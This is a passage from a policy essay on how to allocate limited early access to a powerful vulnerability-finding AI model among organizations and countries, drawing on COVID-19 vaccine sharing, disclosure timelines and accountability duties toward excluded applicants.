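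Doubling the weight moves the operator ahead of the vendor, as would any weight above about 1.33. The tax-software maker would need a weight above 2.67 to pass the vendor. One objection is that the weighting counts the lack of other defenses among the operator's customers twice, since it is already part of the reason access cuts their risk by 15 points. The extra weight is justified only if the allocator has a separate reason for it, for example, that these customers are poorer and would take longer to recover from losing their savings.

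A small error in the estimates could also change the ranking. If access cut the risk to the vendor's users by 1.4 percentage points instead of 2, the vendor would protect 5.6 million people and rank below the operator even without weighting. No allocator can measure such risks to within half a point.

The hospital network comes last under every rule so far. This may seem wrong, because an attack on a hospital can kill people, while an attack on tax software mostly delays refunds. Each of the network's 5 million patients would have to count 12 times as much as an ordinary user for the network to match the tax-software maker's weighted score. That weight is easy to accept for a patient who would miss dialysis, but most would lose an appointment. The allocator should therefore estimate how many patients face serious harm rather than multiply everyone by 12.

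Finally, adding the scores together can count the same benefit twice. If the mobile-money operator runs on the vendor's cloud, some of its customers appear in both rows, and fixing the vendor's flaws may already lower their risk. The allocator should therefore recalculate the remaining scores after each admission.

### How countries shared vaccines

The COVID-19 pandemic produced the most detailed recent attempt to answer the same kind of question. Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) proposed the Fair Priority Model for sharing scarce vaccines between countries. It rests on three values: benefiting people and limiting harm, giving priority to the disadvantaged, and showing equal moral concern for everyone. The model has three phases:

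1. **Prevent early deaths.** Countries where each dose would save the most years of life come first. The measure compares a person's age at death with the best life expectancy found anywhere, so a life saved at a given age counts the same in Kenya as in Japan.
2. **Reduce serious economic and social harm.** Years of life still count, but so do reductions in poverty and in lost national income.
3. **Stop the spread.** Countries with the highest transmission rates come first, until every country has enough doses.

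Under the model, a government may favor its own citizens until it has enough vaccine to keep each infected person from infecting more than one other on average. It should then release further doses to countries that can't do the same. An American allocator could adopt a similar limit and stop adding well-defended American firms when the next one would gain little. Security has no measure as convenient as the transmission rate, so the allocator would have to judge when it had reached that limit.

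At the time, the WHO planned to share doses by population, starting with enough for 3% of each country and continuing to 20%. Emanuel and colleagues objected that countries with equal populations can have very different needs, and that nobody would hand out HIV drugs by population. However, *Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine* modeled a supply of 2 billion doses and found that allocating them by population was efficient and equitable. A simple rule can work well when everyone faces roughly the same danger, but it is less promising for software because countries differ widely in what they run and how quickly they patch it.

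Critics also disputed the values. *Combatting Covid-19* calls the Fair Priority Model "gratuitously and unethically selective" and says it offers little on sharing between countries. The criticism about sharing is hard to accept, since the model ranks countries by a stated measure in every phase. The charge of selectivity is stronger, because many people reject counting a younger person's life for more. Early access would raise similar disputes about whether a day without banking is worse than a day without a tax office.

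The actual distribution of COVID-19 vaccines was less fair than any of these proposals. COVAX, the international program for buying and distributing the vaccines, planned to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered 957 million, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* (Pushkaran, Chattu and Narayanan, 2024), and its contracts reserved about a fifth of those for rich countries. Rich countries had also made their own deals with manufacturers. By the end of 2021, Canada had bought enough doses for four and a half times its population. *What vaccine inequity has taught us* puts vaccination rates at 75% in high-income countries and under 2% in some low-income ones.

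COVAX also expected nearly three-quarters of its initial supply from one company in India, so it fell 90 million doses short when India banned exports during its own outbreak, as *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* recounts. It started without cash and couldn't sign contracts as early as its richer competitors. Its recipients weren't always ready either. Pushkaran and colleagues cite a finding that 58% of immunization centers in Nigeria had no electricity.

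COVAX did much better in the end. Gavi (2023), which helped run it, reports that the program had supplied nearly 2 billion doses to 146 economies when it closed in December 2023. Gavi credits COVAX with helping to prevent at least 2.7 million deaths, and reports that 57% of people in the poorer participating economies had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide.

So COVAX came close to its target about two years late. A late vaccine still saves lives if the virus is still spreading, but access that arrives two years late gives defenders no head start over attackers. An allocator should also learn from how rich countries got around COVAX. If Anthropic reserved places for poor countries in one program while selling the same access faster through another, the reserved places would do little to change who gets access first.

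### Trading virus samples for vaccines

The WHO has a different arrangement for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples, complaining that companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under a framework that countries adopted in 2011, a company that receives samples from the WHO's laboratory network must sign a binding contract and offer benefits in return, as WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains.

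Under the WHO's *SMTA 2* contract, vaccine and antiviral makers must choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10% of the vaccine they make in a pandemic to the WHO as they produce it. By the WHO's count, 15 such makers have signed, securing about four times as much pandemic vaccine as was available in the 2009 swine flu pandemic. No influenza pandemic has tested whether they will deliver, but they made their commitments before anyone urgently needed the doses.

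A similar contract for early access might give a developer incident data from national response teams in return for 10% of its places, which would go to organizations the teams nominate. In June that would have meant 15 of the 150 places. Anthropic would have less reason to agree than a vaccine maker, which needs the virus, because Anthropic can find flaws without any data from Kenya. Kenya could bargain better if it acted with other countries, or if attacks there often gave early warning of attacks elsewhere.

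Extending the idea to other diseases has been slow. In November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported that countries were still negotiating a wider system for sharing samples and benefits, and hoped to finish by May 2027.

### Where the comparison with vaccines fails

An unjust government that receives too many vaccine doses can usually do no worse than waste them or keep them for its friends, but one that receives Mythos can use it to look for ways into another country's hospital computers. Emanuel and colleagues could therefore argue that an unjust government's people should normally still get vaccines, but an allocator can't apply that reasoning directly to the model.

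Access to Mythos is also scarce for different reasons than vaccine doses are. A dose can be used only once, but a hospital that uses Mythos takes up computing power and leaves the model available to others. Places are scarce mainly because each one carries some risk and takes staff time to vet. This changes when an allocator shares the model's benefits, such as a patch, without sharing the model. A patch is much more like a vaccine than Mythos is, and the allocator can give it to people it would never trust with an account.

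### Leaks

A leak could cancel the benefits of wider access. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private chat group, including an Anthropic contractor, got into Mythos the day Anthropic announced it. The group reportedly guessed where the model was hosted, using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg reported that they hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's systems.

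David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. His warning is reasonable in general, but this case is weak evidence for a short partner list. The reported route ran through Anthropic's own vendor, so rejecting a small tax-software company wouldn't have blocked it. Lindner also estimated that thousands of people at the first partners probably had access, so one large partner may create more risk than several small ones.

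Suppose, in the invented example, that a leak would lead to attacks on 500 million people who would otherwise have escaped them. Admitting the hospital network protects 0.5 million people, so it does more good than harm only if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 0.1 percentage points (0.5/500). The limits are 0.6 points for the tax-software maker, 1.2 for the operator and 1.6 for the vendor, before any extra weighting. Admitting the vendor justifies the most risk, but it may also add more risk, because the vendor may have a thousand times as many employees with a login.

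Anthropic reduces the risk by watching users more closely. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) reports that specialists in the October program accept more surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. According to the Korean post, participants must let Anthropic retain data, and those in the basic tier must adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods by 15 December. Individuals can apply only for that tier. These rules are sensible, but a foreign health ministry may be wary of letting an American company keep the data.

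Another approach is to give an organization the model's findings without open-ended use of the model. Anthropic's code-scanning product does this for enterprise customers, using Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches. This gives users fewer ways to misuse the model, though they could still submit code that belongs to others, especially open-source code. It would suit a hospital network that mainly wants to know what to fix.

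### Hostile governments

It is easier to refuse access to an agency that attacks other countries than to a hospital whose government can order it to hand over its account. Even an honest hospital couldn't stop its government from misusing the account, so it may have to rely on fixes from the makers of its software instead of having its own access.

Excluding whole countries also has drawbacks for those who exclude them. Just Security points out that Chinese and Russian companies without early access will stay vulnerable when criminals get similar models, and that their governments will fear American attacks in the meantime. That may push China to develop its own model faster, although Just Security says it could also make China more willing to negotiate.

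The allocator's own government may limit the list too. Before the June expansion, the Trump administration was reportedly fighting a plan to add 70 organizations to Project Glasswing. An allocator in that position should record which applicants it would have admitted, so that others can tell whether the allocator or the government kept an applicant out.

### Too few people to handle the findings

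MP-IDSA warns that the number of serious flaws a model like Mythos finds could overwhelm Indian institutions, most of which are short of resources. The developers of the Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found. A team that can fix six a week would need about 45 weeks to fix that many, and by then attackers might well have a comparable model.

The model can write many of the patches, but *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, from Thailand's national cyber response team, ThaiCERT, stresses that qualified experts must review and approve every code change. A small team can start with the flaws attackers are most likely to use. Just Security notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of known vulnerabilities. That share could rise now that AI can write exploits cheaply, so the team shouldn't assume it can safely ignore the rest.

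Understaffed organizations need not automatically go last. Emanuel and colleagues thought it fair to withhold doses that a country could not administer, but added that fairness might also require helping poorer countries build the capacity to do so. In the invented example, the tax-software maker's 30 points depend on its ability to fix what the model finds. If it can fix only a third of the risk, it protects 1 million people instead of 3 million, and lending it two engineers might do more good than admitting another company.

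### The case for opening the models to everyone

All these rules assume that someone should control access. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that governments and companies should put most of their effort elsewhere. Its case runs roughly as follows:

1. Open-weight models lag the best closed ones by only six to nine months, according to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Restrictions therefore can't keep dangerous abilities from attackers for long.
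2. Meanwhile, they give a few companies and US agencies control over who benefits. A government can also use them to punish a company it dislikes.
3. They draw money and attention away from patching and sturdier systems. The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the US civilian cyber defense agency for 2027.
4. Open models let many people look for problems, and poorer countries can adapt them cheaply. If the US restricts its own, those countries will turn to Chinese ones.

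The third point is persuasive about government priorities. A country makes a poor choice when it argues for weeks about a model while cutting the agency that helps hospitals repair their systems. But controlling access and building resilience don't always compete. Anthropic can vet applicants without using the agency's budget, and people can learn from the model's findings what to repair.

Just Security agrees that restriction only gains time, but replies that this head start gives defenders a chance. Six to nine months is short for a government program but long enough to repair many widely used products. Opening a model is also hard to undo because nobody can recall downloaded copies, whereas an overly cautious allocator can admit more applicants the next week.

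This reply is weaker if attackers already have what they need. MP-IDSA reports that two security firms, Vidoc and AISLE, used cheaper public models to reproduce findings similar to those of Mythos, though less accurately. A flaw is easier to find once someone has announced it, so these tests don't show that the cheaper models would have found the same flaws first. Still, an allocator should keep running such comparisons, because there is no reason to make a hospital wait for a model that is no more useful to criminals than the ones they already have.

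The Stimson Center concedes that temporarily restricting access to Mythos may have been right. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the restriction should last and who should control it. General release with filters doesn't resolve this disagreement, because Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, including much of what defenders want to do.

### A draft order for 150 places

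An allocator could put all its judgments into one formula, but the invented example shows how easily half a percentage point can change the result. It would be safer to divide the places into groups, so that one bad estimate can't distort the whole list. With 150 places, as in June, that might mean:

- **90 places for makers of shared software,** ranked by added protection, wherever they are based. Reach would break near ties but wouldn't exclude anyone.
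- **45 places for organizations whose users have no substitute defense,** with no minimum number of users. The allocator would check that each can handle the findings, or can get help to do so.
- **15 places for nominees of national response teams** in countries with nobody else on the list. This borrows the 10% from the influenza contracts.

Every recipient would have to meet the security requirements, and the allocator would use a lottery to choose among applicants it can't rank on the evidence. It would admit perhaps 30 at a time and recalculate the order after each batch, since early fixes may already have protected some of the people further down the list.

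The split of 90, 45 and 15 is a judgment, and other people could reasonably choose a different one. A country that relies mostly on locally written software would want more places in the second group. Of the four invented applicants, the vendor would probably get in through the first group, and the operator and the tax-software maker through the second. The hospital network would probably miss out, though a scan of its in-house software might give it much of the same protection.

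## Meeting duties to those left out

The hospital network in the invented example would probably get neither a place on the list nor a vote on who gets one. Its managers could still ask why the allocator turned them down, expect a warning when their software needs an urgent fix, and complain if the program made them less safe. An allocator can give reasons, send warnings and hear complaints without a world government. Several legal and semi-legal sources already set out parts of these duties, but most bind only states or no one.

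### What existing rules require

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. The court didn't find that Albania had laid them. It relied partly on what lawyers call due diligence, every state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

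States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by a group of international lawyers, treats it as binding there, and so do France and the Netherlands. The US and the UK say states' behavior has not yet established such a rule.

Even on the broader view, the duty covers only a small part of early access. The US would have to act if it knew that a gang was attacking Kenyan hospitals from servers in Virginia. But a flaw in a program that runs in Nairobi isn't a danger on American territory, and nothing in the case suggests that a state must share its best tools for finding mines. The principle that carries over best from the judgment is that someone who knows about a hidden danger should warn the people heading toward it.

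The UN norms of 2015 are more relevant. Experts from 20 governments agreed on eleven norms for states in cyberspace, including one that states should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information about available remedies. At the UN's cybersecurity forum in March, Digital Watch records, the Dutch delegation called the norms voluntary but said they create a mutual expectation of responsible conduct. Kenya could cite this norm against a government that withheld a fix, but couldn't take that government to court over it. The EU has a binding rule on reporting. Since 11 September, its Cyber Resilience Act has required the organizations that look after open-source projects to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, although it exempts them from penalties.

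The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies. Under these principles, a company should check whether its work might harm people's rights, act on what it finds, track and report the results, and help repair harm that it caused or contributed to. No international court enforces the principles, but some national laws, such as France's 2017 vigilance law, have made parts of them compulsory for large companies. The principles apply more strongly to publishing details of a flaw than to refusing an applicant, because publication may contribute to an attack on a clinic that hasn't installed the fix.

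The fourth source is an idea from *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), by the legal scholars Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart. They observed that national regulators, international bodies and private organizations increasingly make decisions that affect people far away. They argued that such decision-makers should give reasons, let affected people take part and allow review, much as a government agency must at home, all of which is possible without a world state.

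A dispute over shrimp shows how people can win fairer treatment from another country's government without a vote in its elections. The US had banned shrimp from countries that didn't protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the appeals body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) criticized American officials for giving rejected countries no real hearing, no written reasons and no appeal. The US changed its procedure, which gave exporters in India and Thailand fairer treatment and survived a challenge in 2001. But the US had already agreed to the WTO's rules and its tribunal, and no tribunal has comparable authority over an early-access list.

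### Publishing criteria and giving reasons

Outsiders can't object to a rule they have never seen, so the first duty is to publish the criteria. This costs little, apart from the work of catching applicants who tailor their answers. Anthropic did much better on this in October than in June. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, lists five factors that may count against an organization:

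- Its main business isn't defensive.
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does.
- Someone where it operates could divert its access or force it to hand that access over.
- It mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.
- It has applied for a tier with stricter requirements.

These factors are too general to explain a particular refusal. Anthropic might refuse a Nairobi hospital because its login system is weak, which the hospital could fix in a month, or because Anthropic thinks Kenya's government could seize the hospital's account, which the hospital can't fix. Anthropic aims to send applicants a decision or a request for more information within seven business days, but it doesn't promise to explain a refusal. It reviews every applicant for the highest tier together with the US government, so it may not always be free to do so.

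OpenAI says that support staff for its Daybreak program can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. The program also isn't available in every region. Some secrecy makes sense, because a fraudster who learns which check failed knows what to fake next time. But "we couldn't confirm who owns your organization" reveals little to a fraudster and tells an honest applicant what to fix. If rejected hospitals keep reapplying with the same problem, the allocator's reasons are too vague. Refusal rates by region would show whether the allocator is turning away whole countries without saying so.

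The June directive did worst on this duty. The government's letter gave no specific reasons, even to Anthropic, so the company had little to pass on to a hospital in Milan. A government can protect its evidence and still say what kind of danger it sees, whom it wants to stop and what would end the ban.

### Warning people before or when a fix appears

Whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maintainers first, because they can fix it. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company will aim to make serious flaws public 30 days after reporting them, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. For other flaws, the limit is 45 days. These limits replace a 90-day limit for both and apply to flaws reported from 1 January 2027. After a patch, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before it publishes full technical details,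 down from 45.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the reason for the change is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so staying silent for 90 days no longer keeps it secret. Shorter deadlines will help outsiders if they make maintainers publish fixes sooner. But in the invented country B, where owners take 60 days to install a fix, full details will be public for the last 30 of those days instead of the last 15. Skilled attackers often don't need those details, so the extra 15 days will mostly help less skilled ones.

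Flaws are more dangerous when they have no patch. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic still holds serious flaws that have passed its existing 90-day deadline. The company is giving their maintainers 30 more days and will then publish the reports. A bank with a security team can switch off the affected feature while it waits for a patch, but a clinic without one may not even hear about the problem. However, Anthropic may give maintainers who are making progress another 14 days, and it agrees on separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run power plants.

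Anthropic's policy covers vendors, maintainers and outside coordinators who step in when a maintainer doesn't answer, but it has no regular step for telling the national response teams of countries that depend on the software. An allocator could tell those teams two days in advance which product will need an urgent update, without describing the flaw. The main drawback is the risk of a leak, as happened with PHP, and some response teams work closely with spy agencies. Where that risk is too high, the allocator can send every team the same plain instructions when the patch comes out. The allocator isn't meeting this duty if the team in Washington regularly hears days before the team in Nairobi.

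### Scanning software for people who can't use the model

Anthropic already scans open-source programs on behalf of people who will never have an account. Its public dashboard of the results (Anthropic, 2026) includes a high-severity flaw in DHIS2, which health ministries in Kenya and dozens of other countries use to collect data from clinics. Kenyan patients could benefit if the maintainers fix the flaw and the ministry installs the fix.

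Scanning is now much faster than checking the results. In early October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 suspected flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 suspected flaws and 6,376 reviewed. Outside security firms had confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real, so most of the rest may well be real too, although the firms looked first at the flaws that seemed most serious.

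The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by then, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have yet to report many real flaws because they lack the capacity, which is awkward for a company with a duty to warn. Reporting everything at once might not help, though, because some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Techzine.

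OSS Scanner, a free service Anthropic launched in October, sends reports straight to projects that sign up, without human review. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service accepts established projects that are critical to security, based partly on how many people depend on them and how exposed they are to remote attack. It usually turns away new projects and modified copies of existing ones, so a health ministry that has adapted a program for its own use might not qualify. It is also meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws. That is sensible because unreviewed reports include false alarms, but it leaves out the projects with the fewest people.

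Privately owned software needs another route. Under Anthropic's October terms, a verified security firm can apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff use the model on a customer's code and the customer receives only a report or the repaired code. A Kenyan firm could check a hospital's records system this way without the hospital having an account. The hospital would have to trust the firm with its code, and someone would have to pay for the firm's time as well as the model. The allocator could reserve some of its free credits for this. If the customers' confirmed flaws are still unfixed a year later, the allocator should have paid for engineers to fix them too.

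### Helping people fix flaws and install the fixes

The dashboard also shows how much repair work remains. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its figures for May to a security mailing list, which makes a comparison possible:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
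| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. The real backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check and some may be false alarms. Many reports are also recent. The totals for the two dates aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic removed duplicates in November (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The dashboard doesn't show how many machines have installed the fixes, in Kenya or anywhere else.

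Most of the help so far has come as credits for using Anthropic's models, including the $35 million fund for open-source software that the company started in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) lists what the fund pays for: patching flaws in widely used projects, automating that work so other projects can copy it, and redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack. It also points out that credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

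This criticism applies even more to the clinics and small banks that install the fixes. A clinic that takes 60 days to install a patch may need a technician, a spare server to test the patch on, and a few hours when nobody needs the records system. In the invented example, getting country B's owners to install fixes in 30 days reduced exposure more than early access did. An allocator that can't send technicians to every clinic could fund national response teams or the companies that host many clinics' systems.

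This is probably the most expensive of the duties, and the money can easily go to well-known projects whose maintainers are good at writing applications. The allocator can't detect this by counting grants, and should check whether installation times are falling in the countries that were slowest. Internet scans can measure this for at least some software.

### Hearing complaints

An applicant who thinks the allocator made a mistake needs someone else to look at the decision. Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access after granting it, but its help page describes no way to appeal such a decision or a refusal.

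OpenAI has been blunter. In the community forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained that OpenAI's program had rejected them even though they had passed the identity check. Anthropic's program had accepted the researcher at once, and OpenAI's had accepted a coworker on the same team. An OpenAI support agent replied that the program didn't allow "retries or appeals" and that staff couldn't explain the result, though OpenAI later agreed to keep looking into the case.

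One frustrated applicant is weak evidence that many refusals are wrong. But OpenAI has since admitted a fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected accounts, apologized, and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of regaining access. It now lets some people whose verification failed try again, but this isn't an appeal, because they repeat the same automated check and still can't ask a person whether it was wrong.

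In a basic appeal, someone who had no part in the first decision would review the file and answer within, say, ten working days. This would take staff time, and fraudsters would appeal too. People who never applied also need a way to report harm, such as an address where a clinic can report that it was attacked through a flaw the allocator had just published. If no appeal ever succeeds, the reviewers may be upholding refusals without examining them, or the original decisions may have been good. The allocator can find out by asking an outside reviewer to re-decide a random sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions.

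### Repairing harm

The easy cases are those in which the allocator's own actions did the damage. In July, according to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached real organizations during misconfigured security tests. A company in that position should tell the organizations what happened and pay for any cleanup.

Harm to organizations that patch slowly is much harder to prove. If criminals break into a clinic 40 days after a patch is released, they may have learned about the flaw from Anthropic's report, from the patch or from their own model. If victims had to prove which, almost none would be compensated. Even when responsibility is settled, payment can take decades. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice set the amount Albania owed the United Kingdom in 1949, but the two countries didn't settle the debt until the 1990s.

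An allocator could instead fund emergency help for small organizations attacked through any flaw that its program had recently made public, without asking how the attackers learned about it. If 200 organizations a year needed $50,000 each, the fund would cost $10 million a year. That is less than a third of the face value of the August credits, though cash costs a company more than credits do. The fund shouldn't pay organizations that could easily have installed the fix but didn't. If it turns down nearly every claim or has most of its money left at the end of the year, its rules are probably too strict.

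### African proposals for binding accountability

So far, nearly all of these duties depend on the allocator's goodwill. Research ICT Africa's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*, which draws on a 2026 conference of African scholars and practitioners, argues that Africa has relied too long on advisory committees and symbolic consultation. It proposes making accountability binding in three ways:

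1. **Administrative action.** When an algorithm performs a public function, such as deciding who gets welfare or credit, courts would hold it to the standards of lawfulness, reasonableness and fair procedure that apply to officials.
2. **Oversight councils.** Citizen-led bodies with powers set by statute could suspend harmful systems and order changes to their design.
3. **Impact assessments.** Developers would have to assess the effects on local communities, using local knowledge, before deploying a system.

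The first would help people most when they are refused access. South Africa's constitution gives people a right to written reasons when administrative action harms their rights. If a Kenyan law treated refusals of early access the same way, a hospital could ask a court in Nairobi to order an explanation. The court would have trouble enforcing that order against a company with no office or assets in Kenya, but less trouble if the company had government contracts there.

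An oversight council would have less power. It could suspend a model running in Kenya, but it couldn't order a San Francisco company to admit a Kenyan hospital, and suspending a defensive model might leave that hospital worse off. The council might achieve more through purchasing. Several African governments could agree to buy AI services only from companies that warn the governments' response teams at the same time as everyone else's and answer appeals on time. Companies that broke these promises would then lose sales.

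Research ICT Africa also wants an end to arbitrary, unilateral restrictions on advanced AI, a description that fits the June directive well. But its goal is for African countries to have agency and control, including shared regional computing centers, rather than access to foreign models. It would probably see a free scan from Anthropic as useful but also as another form of dependence.

### Whether these duties are a cheap substitute for a say

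Someone in Nairobi could reasonably suspect that powerful organizations offer reasons and warnings to avoid giving up power. The Indian legal scholar B. S. Chimni argued similarly in 2005 that powerful states could co-opt global administrative law. Fairer procedures can make an unequal arrangement look acceptable while leaving the same people in charge. For example, a hospital that receives a letter explaining its refusal still had no part in deciding what kind of hospital should qualify.

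The 2026 record gives this suspicion some support. Anthropic was generous with what it controls and can advertise, such as credits, scans and counts of flaws. Both companies did much less to explain their decisions or allow appeals, which would let outsiders prove a decision wrong. The US government offered neither reasons nor a way to appeal with its June directive.

These duties can help outsiders now. A clinic that gets a working patch this month is safer whatever anyone concludes about global democracy, and it can't wait for a world vote or a treaty. The duties can also help outsiders win more later. Refusal rates by region would be good evidence for a government that wanted to change the criteria, just as the lack of hearings and written reasons helped Asian shrimp exporters win their case.

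This reply justifies starting with the duties, but not stopping there. If Anthropic told the African Union that its help setting the criteria was unnecessary because rejected applicants now receive reasons, the duties would have become a substitute for a say in the criteria, as critics fear. The company could show that it didn't intend this by letting others enforce its promises. For example, it could sign a contract with a group of response teams under which it pays a fixed sum whenever a warning goes out late or an appeal gets no answer.
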